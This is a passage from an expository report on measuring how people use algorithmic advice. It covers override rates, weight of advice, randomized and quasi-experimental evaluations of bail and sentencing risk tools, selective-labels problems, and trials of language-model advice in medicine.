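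The radiologists' results show why it matters whether the tool marked a finding present or absent. The tool marked only 11 percent of the possible findings present, so someone who ignored it and marked every finding absent would have agreed with it 89 percent of the time, the same rate as the commit-first group. That group agreed with 65 percent of the tool's "present" answers and 92 percent of its "absent" ones. Most of its overall agreement came from findings that both the tool and the radiologists marked absent.

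Score bands matter because people are most likely to disagree with a tool near its cutoff. This tool gave each finding a confidence score from 0 to 1 and flagged those at 0.6 or above. When the score was just below the cutoff, between 0.55 and 0.59, the commit-first radiologists overrode the tool's answer of "absent" and marked the finding present in 25 percent of cases. When the score was between 0.60 and 0.65, they marked the finding present in 40 percent of cases and so overrode the tool in the other 60 percent.

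Now suppose the developer lowers the cutoff to 0.55 and the radiologists make exactly the same diagnoses as before. In the band from 0.55 to 0.59, the tool now answers "present", while the radiologists still mark only 25 percent of the findings present. The override rate in that band therefore rises from 25 to 75 percent, and a manager watching a dashboard might conclude that the radiologists had begun to distrust the tool.

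Applying the new cutoff to old decisions gives the override rate to expect if nobody reacts to the change. If the actual rate after the change differs, the difference may be a response to the new advice. Some response is likely, since Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a flag raised the chance of a "present" diagnosis by 11 percentage points in the commit-first group and 24 points in the other. A rise of 11 points would make the new override rate in the band about 64 percent rather than 75.

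Two tools can also have different override rates because they give different advice, and the one overridden more often can lead to better decisions. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make hiring decisions about 25 hypothetical applicants each. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm's recommendations were based only on the applicant's personality type. One version of the algorithm gave whichever recommendation was most often right for that type. Participants overrode it 19.7 percent of the time and made the right decision in 76.2 percent of cases. A second version was designed for sales and communications applicants only, because participants already knew that every engineering applicant was good. Participants overrode this version 25.6 percent of the time and made the right decision in 81.6 percent of cases.

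Calculating each person's override rate shows whether overrides are spread across the staff or come mainly from a few people. This matters most when one decision affects the next. Bail judges vary widely in how often they override. Comparisons between individuals can mislead, however, because people handle different cases and often only a small number of them. With 30 cases each, two people with the same underlying agreement rate of 80 percent could easily show rates of 73 and 87 percent by chance.

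### Numeric advice

Some tools recommend a number, such as a price, a dose or a forecast, and people can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then revises this to 36 percent after seeing a tool's estimate of 50 percent. The weight of advice is (36 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.3, so the pathologist moved 30 percent of the way to the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means the pathologist didn't move, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the tool's estimate.

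As with yes-or-no decisions, the final answer alone doesn't show how far a person moved toward the advice. A pathologist who ends at 48 may have started at 30 and moved almost all the way to the tool's recommendation, or may have started at 48 and ignored the tool. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) uses the weight of advice to tell these cases apart. For a yes-or-no decision, coded as 1 or 0, the weight is 1 if the person switches to the advice, 0 if they keep a different answer, and undefined if they agreed from the start. The average weight is therefore the share of initial disagreements that end in a switch.

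*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people typically moved their estimates about 30 percent of the way towards advice. General practitioners using an AI tool to assess cancer risk moved further, by an average of about 54 percent.

The formula is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If both are 30, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the advice is instead 31 and the final answer is 33, the weight is 3, although the pathologist moved by only three points. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also warns about this instability. A few inflated weights can dominate an average.

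Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist goes from 30 to 20 after the tool suggests 50, the weight is −0.5. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which Rosbach and colleagues note can distort the average. Replacing the negative values also hides cases where people moved away from the recommendation. Another version of the measure uses absolute distances and stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moves toward the recommendation from moves away from it. A pathologist who moves from 30 to 20 and one who moves from 30 to 35 both get a weight of 0.25.

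Regression avoids dividing by a small number by fitting the final answers as a weighted sum of the first estimates and the advice. The coefficient on the advice measures its influence. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend a form that allows for differences between people. Rosbach and colleagues used a similar model with 28 pathology experts and found that the tool's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own. The experts had made their first estimates at least two weeks earlier, so some of the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Regression has trouble separating the two influences when the person and the tool rely on the same information and usually agree.

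The weight people give to advice depends on how far it is from their own view. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice very near or very far from their first estimate than to advice in between. The average weight staff give a tool can therefore change when its recommendations move closer to or further from what they already think, even if they trust it as much as before.

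People in these experiments often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, which gives the advice a weight of zero. But close advice also made them more confident in that estimate. A pathologist who keeps an estimate of 30 after the tool suggests 32 may be sure enough to skip a second opinion. Where confidence affects what happens next, the log should include the person's confidence before and after seeing the advice.

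## Testing what showing the score does

To measure the effect of showing a score, an evaluator needs comparable cases that staff decided without seeing it. The effect is the difference between cases with the score and cases without it, either in the decisions or in what happened afterwards. If staff look up the score mainly when a case is difficult, an evaluator who simply compares the two groups will attribute to the score results that come from the difficulty.

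Three designs deal with this problem, and each relies on stronger assumptions than the one before it.

### Randomising who sees the score

The most reliable design randomizes whether staff see the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Other staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrestee, but the judge received the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody could steer a case into either group, so the groups differed only by chance, even in unrecorded characteristics. The judge kept the final say in both groups, so a court can run such a trial where the law requires a human decision.

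Randomising by case lets the same judge decide cases with and without the score, so differences between judges cannot distort the result. But a judge who sees scores in half the cases may learn to guess them in the other half, which makes the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small. A trial can instead assign the score to some staff and not to others, as researchers did with clinical officers in Kenya. That keeps the control group away from the tool, but it leaves far fewer units to compare, and one unusual officer affects the results of every patient they see.

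### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

When a trial is impossible, an evaluator can compare people just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes. In Kentucky, defendants with 13 and 14 points were probably much alike, but the law recommended release only for those with 13. Release becomes gradually less common as scores rise, so an extra drop between 13 and 14 points measures the effect of the recommendation on defendants near the cutoff. Researchers have also used a cutoff to study sentencing in Virginia.

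This differs slightly from the effect of providing the score, because staff have a score on both sides of the cutoff and only the advice changes. The Dane County trial tested a printout containing the scores, a recommendation and the arrestee's criminal record, so it can't separate their effects. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, report that the judge looked first at the score and record for missed hearings and gave less attention to the recommendation.

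The cutoff design fails if staff can choose which side a case falls on, as a Kentucky officer could by not calling an employer. An unusual concentration of cases on one side of the cutoff is a warning sign. Even a valid comparison of defendants with 13 and 14 points provides little evidence about those with 3 or 22.

### Comparing before and after adoption

Suppose a county adopts a score for felony cases but not for misdemeanours. The release rate then rises from 50 to 60 percent in felony cases and from 80 to 86 percent in misdemeanour cases. From the misdemeanour cases, the evaluator estimates that the felony rate would have risen by 6 points anyway, and attributes the other 4 points to the score. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the average effect of adoption on eligible cases, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If offices adopt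 a score at different dates, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group.

The assumption is often doubtful, because organisations tend to adopt a score as part of a wider reform. Greiner and colleagues report that, at about the same time, Dane County also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant and expanded text-message reminders of court dates. A shorter wait means less time in jail whether or not the judge sees the score, and reminders may reduce missed hearings. A comparison group removes such effects only if the other reforms affected it equally. People who received a citation instead of being taken to jail would not have been a suitable comparison group, because they had no wait in jail to shorten.

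### Why none of these shows full compliance

Suppose that a trial finds the following for every 100 defendants whom the tool recommends for release.

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Misconduct before trial | 12 | 12.5 | +0.5 |

Showing the score led to 5 more releases and 0.5 more cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among the defendants whose release it caused was 0.5 / 5, or 10 percent.

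That calculation requires two assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that showing the score moved nobody from release to detention. If it instead moved 8 defendants to release and 3 to detention, and one of those 3 would have offended if released, the same figures imply 1.5 cases of misconduct among the 8, a rate of 19 percent. The second assumption is that showing the score affects misconduct only through the release decision. This would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants they were "high risk" and this changed how they behaved.

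Even if both assumptions hold, the 10 percent rate applies only to the 5 defendants whose decisions changed. The judge still detained 35 people against the recommendation, and full compliance would have released them too. If they offended at the same 10 percent rate, total misconduct would be 16 per 100. If 40 percent of them offended, it would be 26.5. The trial's results are consistent with any total from 12.5 to 47.5. We might also expect the 35 to differ from the 5, because the judge changed the decision for the 5 but held the others even after seeing advice to release them, perhaps because of something the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

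The cutoff and before-and-after designs have the same limit, since they show results only for decisions that changed. To observe full compliance directly, a trial would need a third group in which staff had to follow every recommendation, and few courts or hospitals would allow that.

### The Public Safety Assessment trial

Dane County randomised hearings from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, final version 2025) covers 1,891 cases from the first year and excludes repeat hearings for the same person. The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail. The table uses counts from the paper's preprint.

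| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

Showing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the printout moved no decisions away from the advice, the formula in the previous section gives a compliance rate of about 19 percent.

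The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 arrestees without the printout and 705 of 948 with it, almost the same share. With the printout, the judge was more lenient where the tool recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended cash bail, and the two shifts cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the overall bail rate would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the overwhelming majority of the hearings. The 1,891 cases therefore provide good evidence about how one person used the tool, but very little about how judges differ. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that with practice he could partly guess the scores in cases where he had no printout, which may have made the measured effect too small.

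#### Measuring errors without seeing them all

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond followed by misconduct. The other is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and no file can show which arrestees those were. Randomisation provides a way round this. In each group,

needless cash bail = people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond − people who got a signature bond and did stay out of trouble

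Nobody knows the first number on the right, but because of the randomisation it should be the same share of both groups, apart from chance. It disappears when the evaluator subtracts one group from the other. The trial can therefore show whether needless bail rose or fell without showing how much of it there was. (One line of this step has its sign reversed in the journal version, but the theorem that follows is correct.)

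The counts that Imai and colleagues give for new arrests show how the method works.

| | Without the printout | With the printout | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 of 943 (22.38%) | 202 of 948 (21.31%) | −1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 of 943 (52.39%) | 503 of 948 (53.06%) | −0.67 points |

The second row counts good decisions, so its rise of 0.67 points means needless bail fell by the same amount. Mistakes fell by 1.74 points in total, but with this many cases the margin of error on such a raw comparison is about 7 points either way. These counts are therefore compatible with a useful improvement or with some harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the details of each case and also find no significant change.

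The method assumes that the score affects outcomes only through the bail decision, but the trial gave reasons to doubt this. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received the printout, and the judge usually mentioned it in open court. More seriously, the office that supervised released defendants normally used the level of supervision on the printout, and chose the level itself in the other cases. The printout could therefore have changed a defendant's behaviour without changing the bail decision. This complicates the count of mistakes, but it doesn't affect a plain comparison of arrests or missed hearings between the two groups, because that comparison measures the printout's total effect.

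Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) make that comparison for the full 30 months in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among arrestees with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge had the printout and 58 percent without it. But new criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

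Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk arrestees poorly in Dane County. Bail also seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it could deter only about 5 percent of arrestees from misconduct. If that is right, even a perfect score would have made little difference to arrests, because the bail decision it informed had little effect on them. It would also mean that cash bail would not have prevented the offences that followed many of the "mistaken" signature bonds in the earlier analysis.

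Before the results were known, Greiner asked Hanson what he would say if the printout had no effect on outcomes. Hanson, who called it the best tool he had, replied, "I'd be astonished." Staff who like a tool can tell an evaluator that they use it, but they can't establish whether it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

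### The judge, the tool and the two together

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but its data still limit how well the tool could have done. Only the disagreements matter for this comparison, and the group without the printout had 284 of them:

- In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail. The files show who went on to a new arrest.
- In 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond.

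The tool would have imposed needless cash bail on everyone among the 195 who had no new arrest, and would have spared at most the 89 from it. It would therefore have set more needless bail than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195, or 54 percent, had a new arrest. Among everyone who received a signature bond in this group, 30 percent had a new arrest.

The unknown cases matter more when both kinds of mistake are counted together. Suppose that 30 percent of the 195 had a new arrest. The tool would then have avoided about 58 bad releases and added about 137 needless bails, a net increase of about 78 mistakes. If all 89 people in the unknown cases would have stayed out of trouble, the tool would also have corrected 89 mistakes, for a total of about 11 fewer. If all of them would have offended, it would have made 89 more mistakes, for a total of about 167 more.

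Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such limits from the actual outcomes and use both groups to narrow them. They find that the tool alone would have set significantly more needless cash bail than the judge. For new arrests, the difference in total mistakes was not significant overall, though it was for non-white arrestees. So the tool did worse than the judge mainly because it was too harsh. How much that matters depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release followed by a new arrest. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the data show that the judge did better. At lower ratios the data are inconclusive, and they do not show that the tool did better at any ratio the researchers tried.

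An evaluator can apply the same method to a tool that nobody used in the trial, if the tool can produce a recommendation for each old case. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an older language model, and found that its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. They also looked for cases where showing the Public Safety Assessment would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for a small group of arrestees with several high scores, which reduced mistakes by about one percentage point.

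### Advice from language models

Chatbots and similar tools built on language models complicate these measurements because their output is free text. An answer may include three possible illnesses and advice to see a doctor "if it gets worse". The decision then has no single recommendation R to match, so an agreement rate has no clear meaning. Researchers can still randomise access to the model and have experts grade the final decisions, or track patients' outcomes.

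Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

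When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

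Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, well below the rate the models achieved alone. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important details. Many people who received a relevant suggestion did not include it in their answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0 percent were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those people listed in their answers. People were therefore only slightly better at picking out the good suggestions than they would have been by choosing at random.

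The participants were acting out a scenario, so they had no pain or fear to describe, and the models are now old. A newer model may produce better questions and fewer wrong suggestions. But the result shows why testing a model alone can give a poor estimate of its effect on users. The models scored better when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users.

#### AI Consult in Kenya

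Trained staff may use such advice better. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult that reads clinicians' notes during visits and alerts them to possible errors. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which supplied the model and was a partner in the research. These are relative reductions, and they measure the quality of clinicians' decisions rather than patients' health.

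*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the group without it, which was not a significant difference. But reviewers who did not know which group a case came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans when officers had the tool.

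Better decisions may have made no difference to patients within two weeks, perhaps because most would have recovered anyway. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had only around 100 treatment failures, and chance alone could make their failure rates differ by more than half a percentage point in either direction, which is over a quarter of the control group's rate.

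Averages can also hide rare cases in which the advice matters a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with her decision to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The case illustrates how the tool can help, but measuring how often it does requires a control group.

Patients never saw the tool, so its advice could affect them only through the officers. The assumption that was a problem in Dane County is therefore more plausible here. But Agweyu and colleagues compared officers with and without the tool, and had no group in which the model treated patients alone. Expert reviewers judged more than 90 percent of 1,000 serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, but this does not measure how well the model would have managed a whole visit.

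### Two standards for a useful tool

| Trial and measure | Tool alone | People without the tool | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, needless cash bail | More than the judge | Total unknown | No significant change |
| Bean and colleagues, relevant condition named | 94.9% | Better than people with a model | Under 34.5% |
| Bean and colleagues, right action chosen | 56.3% | No significant difference from people with a model | Under 44.2% |
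| Kenya, treatment failure | Not tested | 2.0% | 2.2%, not a significant difference |

Comparing the last two columns gives the effect of provision. A stricter test is whether people with the tool do better than both people alone and the tool alone. Human–AI combinations failed this test on average in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* adds that the teams did best at creative work such as writing text or making images.

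A combination can fail the stricter test and still be worth having. If a hospital's doctors are right in 70 percent of cases, its tool in 90 percent and doctors with the tool in 80 percent, using the tool prevents a third of the doctors' errors, even though the combination does worse than the tool alone. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, the comparison that matters is with unaided doctors. If the hospital is free to let the tool decide some cases alone, it needs the stricter comparison too. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that automating some cases and leaving the rest to people achieved nearly all of the available gain, and that also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

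The meta-analysis covers experiments with tools that are now several years old, so its average is a poor forecast for current tools. Its results may also reflect how researchers ran those experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people learn when to trust advice by seeing the correct answer after each case, and raises the possibility that typical study designs gave participants too little of this feedback. Many real decision-makers also lack it, because their decisions determine which outcomes they see (the selective labels problem).

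## Estimating what full compliance would have done

Evaluators can rarely run a trial of full compliance, so they usually estimate its effects from past decisions. It is often easy to work out what the decisions would have been. In Kentucky, judges released 63 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants before the 2011 law and 67 percent after it. The law recommended release for all of them, so Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate in a report for the American Constitution Society that full compliance would have raised the rate by 37 percentage points instead of 4.

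Selective labels make it much harder to estimate what those extra people would have done after release. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose a tool would release 700 defendants. Judges released 600 of them, and 72 of those 600 offended before trial, a rate of 12 percent. The judges detained the other 100. If u is the share of those 100 who would have offended, then

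offence rate under full compliance = (72 + 100u) / 700

| Assumption about the 100 detained people | Offences among the 700 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None would have offended | 72 | 10.3% |
| They resemble the people released (12%) | 84 | 12.0% |
| 20% would have offended | 92 | 13.1% |
| All would have offended | 172 | 24.6% |

An evaluator who applies the 12 percent rate to everyone assumes that the judges learned nothing useful about the people they detained. If the judges had any skill at spotting risk, the true rate is higher.

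In this example, as in Dane County, outcomes are missing only where the tool is more lenient than the judges were. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that the same gap appears wherever an earlier decision screened people in or out. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Three ways to deal with the gap

Imputation estimates each detained defendant's missing outcome from the outcomes of released defendants with a similar record. Suppose that 480 of the 600 released defendants had never missed a hearing, and 10 percent of them offended. The other 120 had missed one, and 20 percent of them offended. That makes 72 offences among the released. If 40 of the detained defendants had never missed a hearing and 60 had missed one, the evaluator would expect 4 + 12 = 16 offences among them. The rate under full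 compliance would then be (72 + 16) / 700, or 12.6 percent.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the two conditions for a single estimate of this kind. Among people with the same record, the judge's choice must be unrelated to how they would behave if released. Judges must also have released some people with every kind of record, so that there is someone to compare the detained people with. The first condition often fails in court. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of defendants who seem responsible. Judges are more likely to release them, and they are also more likely to return to court, but the file does not record how they seemed. Released people then behave better than detained people with the same record would have. If the 100 would have offended at twice the rate of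 released people with the same record, the result would be 14.9 percent instead of 12.6.

Another approach uses lenient judges. Suppose the court randomly assigned 350 of the 700 cases to each of two judges. The strict judge released 280 people, of whom 30 offended, and the lenient judge released 320, of whom 42 offended. Only 30 of the lenient judge's cases have unknown outcomes, because those people were not released. If that judge had released all 350, between 42 and 72 would have offended, a rate between 12.0 and 20.6 percent. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the same range applies to all 700.

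The comparison also suggests how often people at the margin offend. The lenient judge released 40 more people and had 12 more offences, so 30 percent of these extra people offended, far above the 12 percent for all released people. Like the earlier calculation from trial results, this one assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released, and that the judges affect behaviour only through the release decision. It also needs far more than 350 cases per judge, since chance alone could produce much of a difference this small. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of judges as an "instrument", the statistical term for something that changes the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision.

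The third approach is to report bounds. Without any assumptions, the estimate ranges from 10.3 to 24.6 percent. An evaluator can narrow that range by assuming a limit on how much the detained people differed from released people with the same record. If the detained people would have offended at one to two times the rate of those released people, the range is 12.6 to 14.9 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops similar bounds that use the recorded characteristics.

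Bounds are more useful when the evaluator works backwards from the decision. A county that would accept an offence rate of up to 15 percent could accept full compliance as long as no more than 33 of the 100 detained people would have offended. Of the extra people the lenient judge released, 30 percent offended, so this county would have little margin for error.

The rate also leaves out the benefit of releasing 100 more people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative that assigns a cost to detention as well as to each offence. If 20 of the 100 would have offended, the judges detained five people for every one they stopped from offending, and the county has to decide whether that is worth it.

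### The bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues first circulated as a working paper in 2017, contains the best-known estimate of what courts could gain from using an algorithm in bail decisions. They trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to detain. To deal with the missing outcomes, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

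According to Stevenson and Doleac, the simulation suggests that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. Every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data and concluded that a key problem was judges treating "noise" as useful information.

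The 24 percent estimate assumes that the algorithm replaces the judge. A court that gives judges the same predictions as advice will get that result only if they follow it, and judges in Virginia fell far short of full compliance.

### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk* describes fears that this would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the state's prison system. To free up beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk tool to choose which ones to divert.

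The tool applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds only 9. The commission set the cutoff to pick out the 25 percent with the lowest risk. If a defendant scores below it, the judge's cover sheet has a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself appears further into the worksheets.

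When the guidelines recommend jail (12 months or less), diversion means probation or another sentence without incarceration. When they recommend prison (more than 12 months), a jail sentence also counts as diversion.

Virginia piloted a version of the tool in six judicial circuits. *Risk Assessment*, an evaluation by the National Center for State Courts, found that this version identified good candidates for diversion and that its benefits exceeded its costs. Virginia introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

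#### How judges responded

Stevenson and Doleac released a draft of their study of the statewide tool in 2019 and published the final version in 2024. In the draft, defendants just below the cutoff, who received the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. In the *Online Appendix* to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months.

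The tool's recommendations influenced judges, but judges still overrode most of the recommendations for diversion. In the draft, they diverted 44 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 16 percent of those it did not. In the 2018 report, individual judges' diversion rates for low-risk offenders ranged from around 20 percent to almost 70 percent.

The tool did not achieve its aim. The 2018 report found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders fell from 34 to 33 percent after adoption. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. The appendix compares eligible with ineligible cases before and after adoption. It estimates rises of 1.0 point in incarceration and 0.8 points in new felony convictions within three years, both small enough to be due to chance.

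The legislature wanted a tool that only reduced sentences, but judges seem to have taken a missing recommendation as a reason to be harsher. A recommendation that made some sentences lighter could therefore leave the total unchanged. In the draft's estimates, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

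#### Why reoffending did not fall

In theory, moving prison beds from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac think one reason it didn't is that judges were lenient with young defendants. In the draft, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and guidelines recommendation, both above and below the cutoff. In the appendix, their sentences were roughly a quarter shorter than those of comparable older defendants.

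These judges were probably not misjudging the risk. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable. The tool gives young people higher risk scores, so judges who follow this tradition will override it in many of the cases where it predicts the most crime.

The tool was also only slightly better than chance at distinguishing people who would reoffend from those who would not. Its area under the curve was 0.579, where 0.5 is chance. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning model with more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. They suggest that the scores were low because the tool covers people with similar, low-level offences, who are harder to tell apart.

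Because some judges responded to the recommendation much more than others, the effects of higher compliance can be partly observed without a simulation. The draft separately analyzes the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff. Reoffending did not fall in their courts either, and incarceration of black defendants rose by about 4 points relative to white defendants. Like judges overall, they were lenient with young defendants. The evidence is tentative because these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

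### Simulating full compliance in Virginia

To find out how far judges had softened the tool's effect on young people, Stevenson and Doleac replaced actual sentences with simulated ones. The 2019 draft uses three rules:

- A defendant below the cutoff gets no jail or prison time.
- A defendant above the cutoff gets the sentence that a model predicts from the risk score and the guidelines recommendation alone. Two people who match on both get the same sentence, whatever their age, race or sex.
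- A defendant without a score keeps the actual sentence. This covers everyone sentenced before the tool arrived, everyone ineligible for it, and eligible people for whom staff never filled in the form.

They then measured how much incarceration changed for eligible defendants under 23 compared with older ones, and subtracted the same comparison for ineligible defendants. In the draft, full compliance would have raised incarceration among the younger defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, while the actual rise was 4 points. For the relative increase in sentence length under full compliance, the draft's introduction gives 53 percent, but the section on the simulation gives about 45 percent, which matches the results table. The actual increase was about 12 percent.

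The first rule is stricter than Virginia's policy, which allowed a shorter jail term to count as diversion for people facing prison. The 2023 appendix therefore uses four definitions of full compliance. Under all four, low-risk defendants avoid incarceration if the guidelines recommended jail, but the definitions differ in how they treat everyone else.

| Low-risk defendants facing prison | Defendants above the cutoff | Change in incarceration, all eligible | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
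|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | Actual sentence | −19.3 points | +12.1 points |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7.3 | +7.6 |
| 12 months in jail | Average for the same score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 |
| No incarceration | Average for the same score and guidelines | −7.3 | +15.8 |
| *What judges actually did* | | +1.0, not significant | About +4 |

Replacing actual sentences above the cutoff with averages raises the incarceration rate by 12 points, however the simulation treats low-risk defendants. This is probably a side effect of averaging. Suppose judges imprison 84 of 100 similar defendants for a year and divert the other 16. The average sentence is about 10 months, and the simulation gives it to all 100. The incarceration rate rises from 84 to 100 percent even though the total time served stays the same. The two versions that keep actual sentences above the cutoff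 are therefore a better guide to how many people would have gone to jail or prison. They suggest a fall of 7 to 19 points, depending on whether low-risk people facing prison get a year in jail or no jail time.

Under every definition, incarceration rises for young defendants relative to older ones. About 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23. A rough calculation from that share suggests that under the most lenient definition, in the table's top row, incarceration would have fallen by about 10 points for young defendants and 22 points for older ones. Under the definition with the 15.8-point gap, it would have risen by about 4 points for young defendants and fallen by about 11 points for older ones. Reporting only the gap would hide whether incarceration rose for young defendants or just fell by less than it did for older ones.

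In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. The simulations do not support a firm conclusion about race. Depending on the definition, the change in black defendants' incarceration relative to white defendants' ranges from a 2.3-point fall to a 3.4-point rise, and chance could explain any of these results.

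Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences but not reoffending, because they considered it too speculative to infer what crimes people would have committed if they had not been in jail or prison. In their draft, defendants just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be incarcerated, were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than those just below it. Convictions did not differ significantly. Still, full compliance would probably have led to some additional offences by people whom judges incarcerated.

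### The tool for sex offenders

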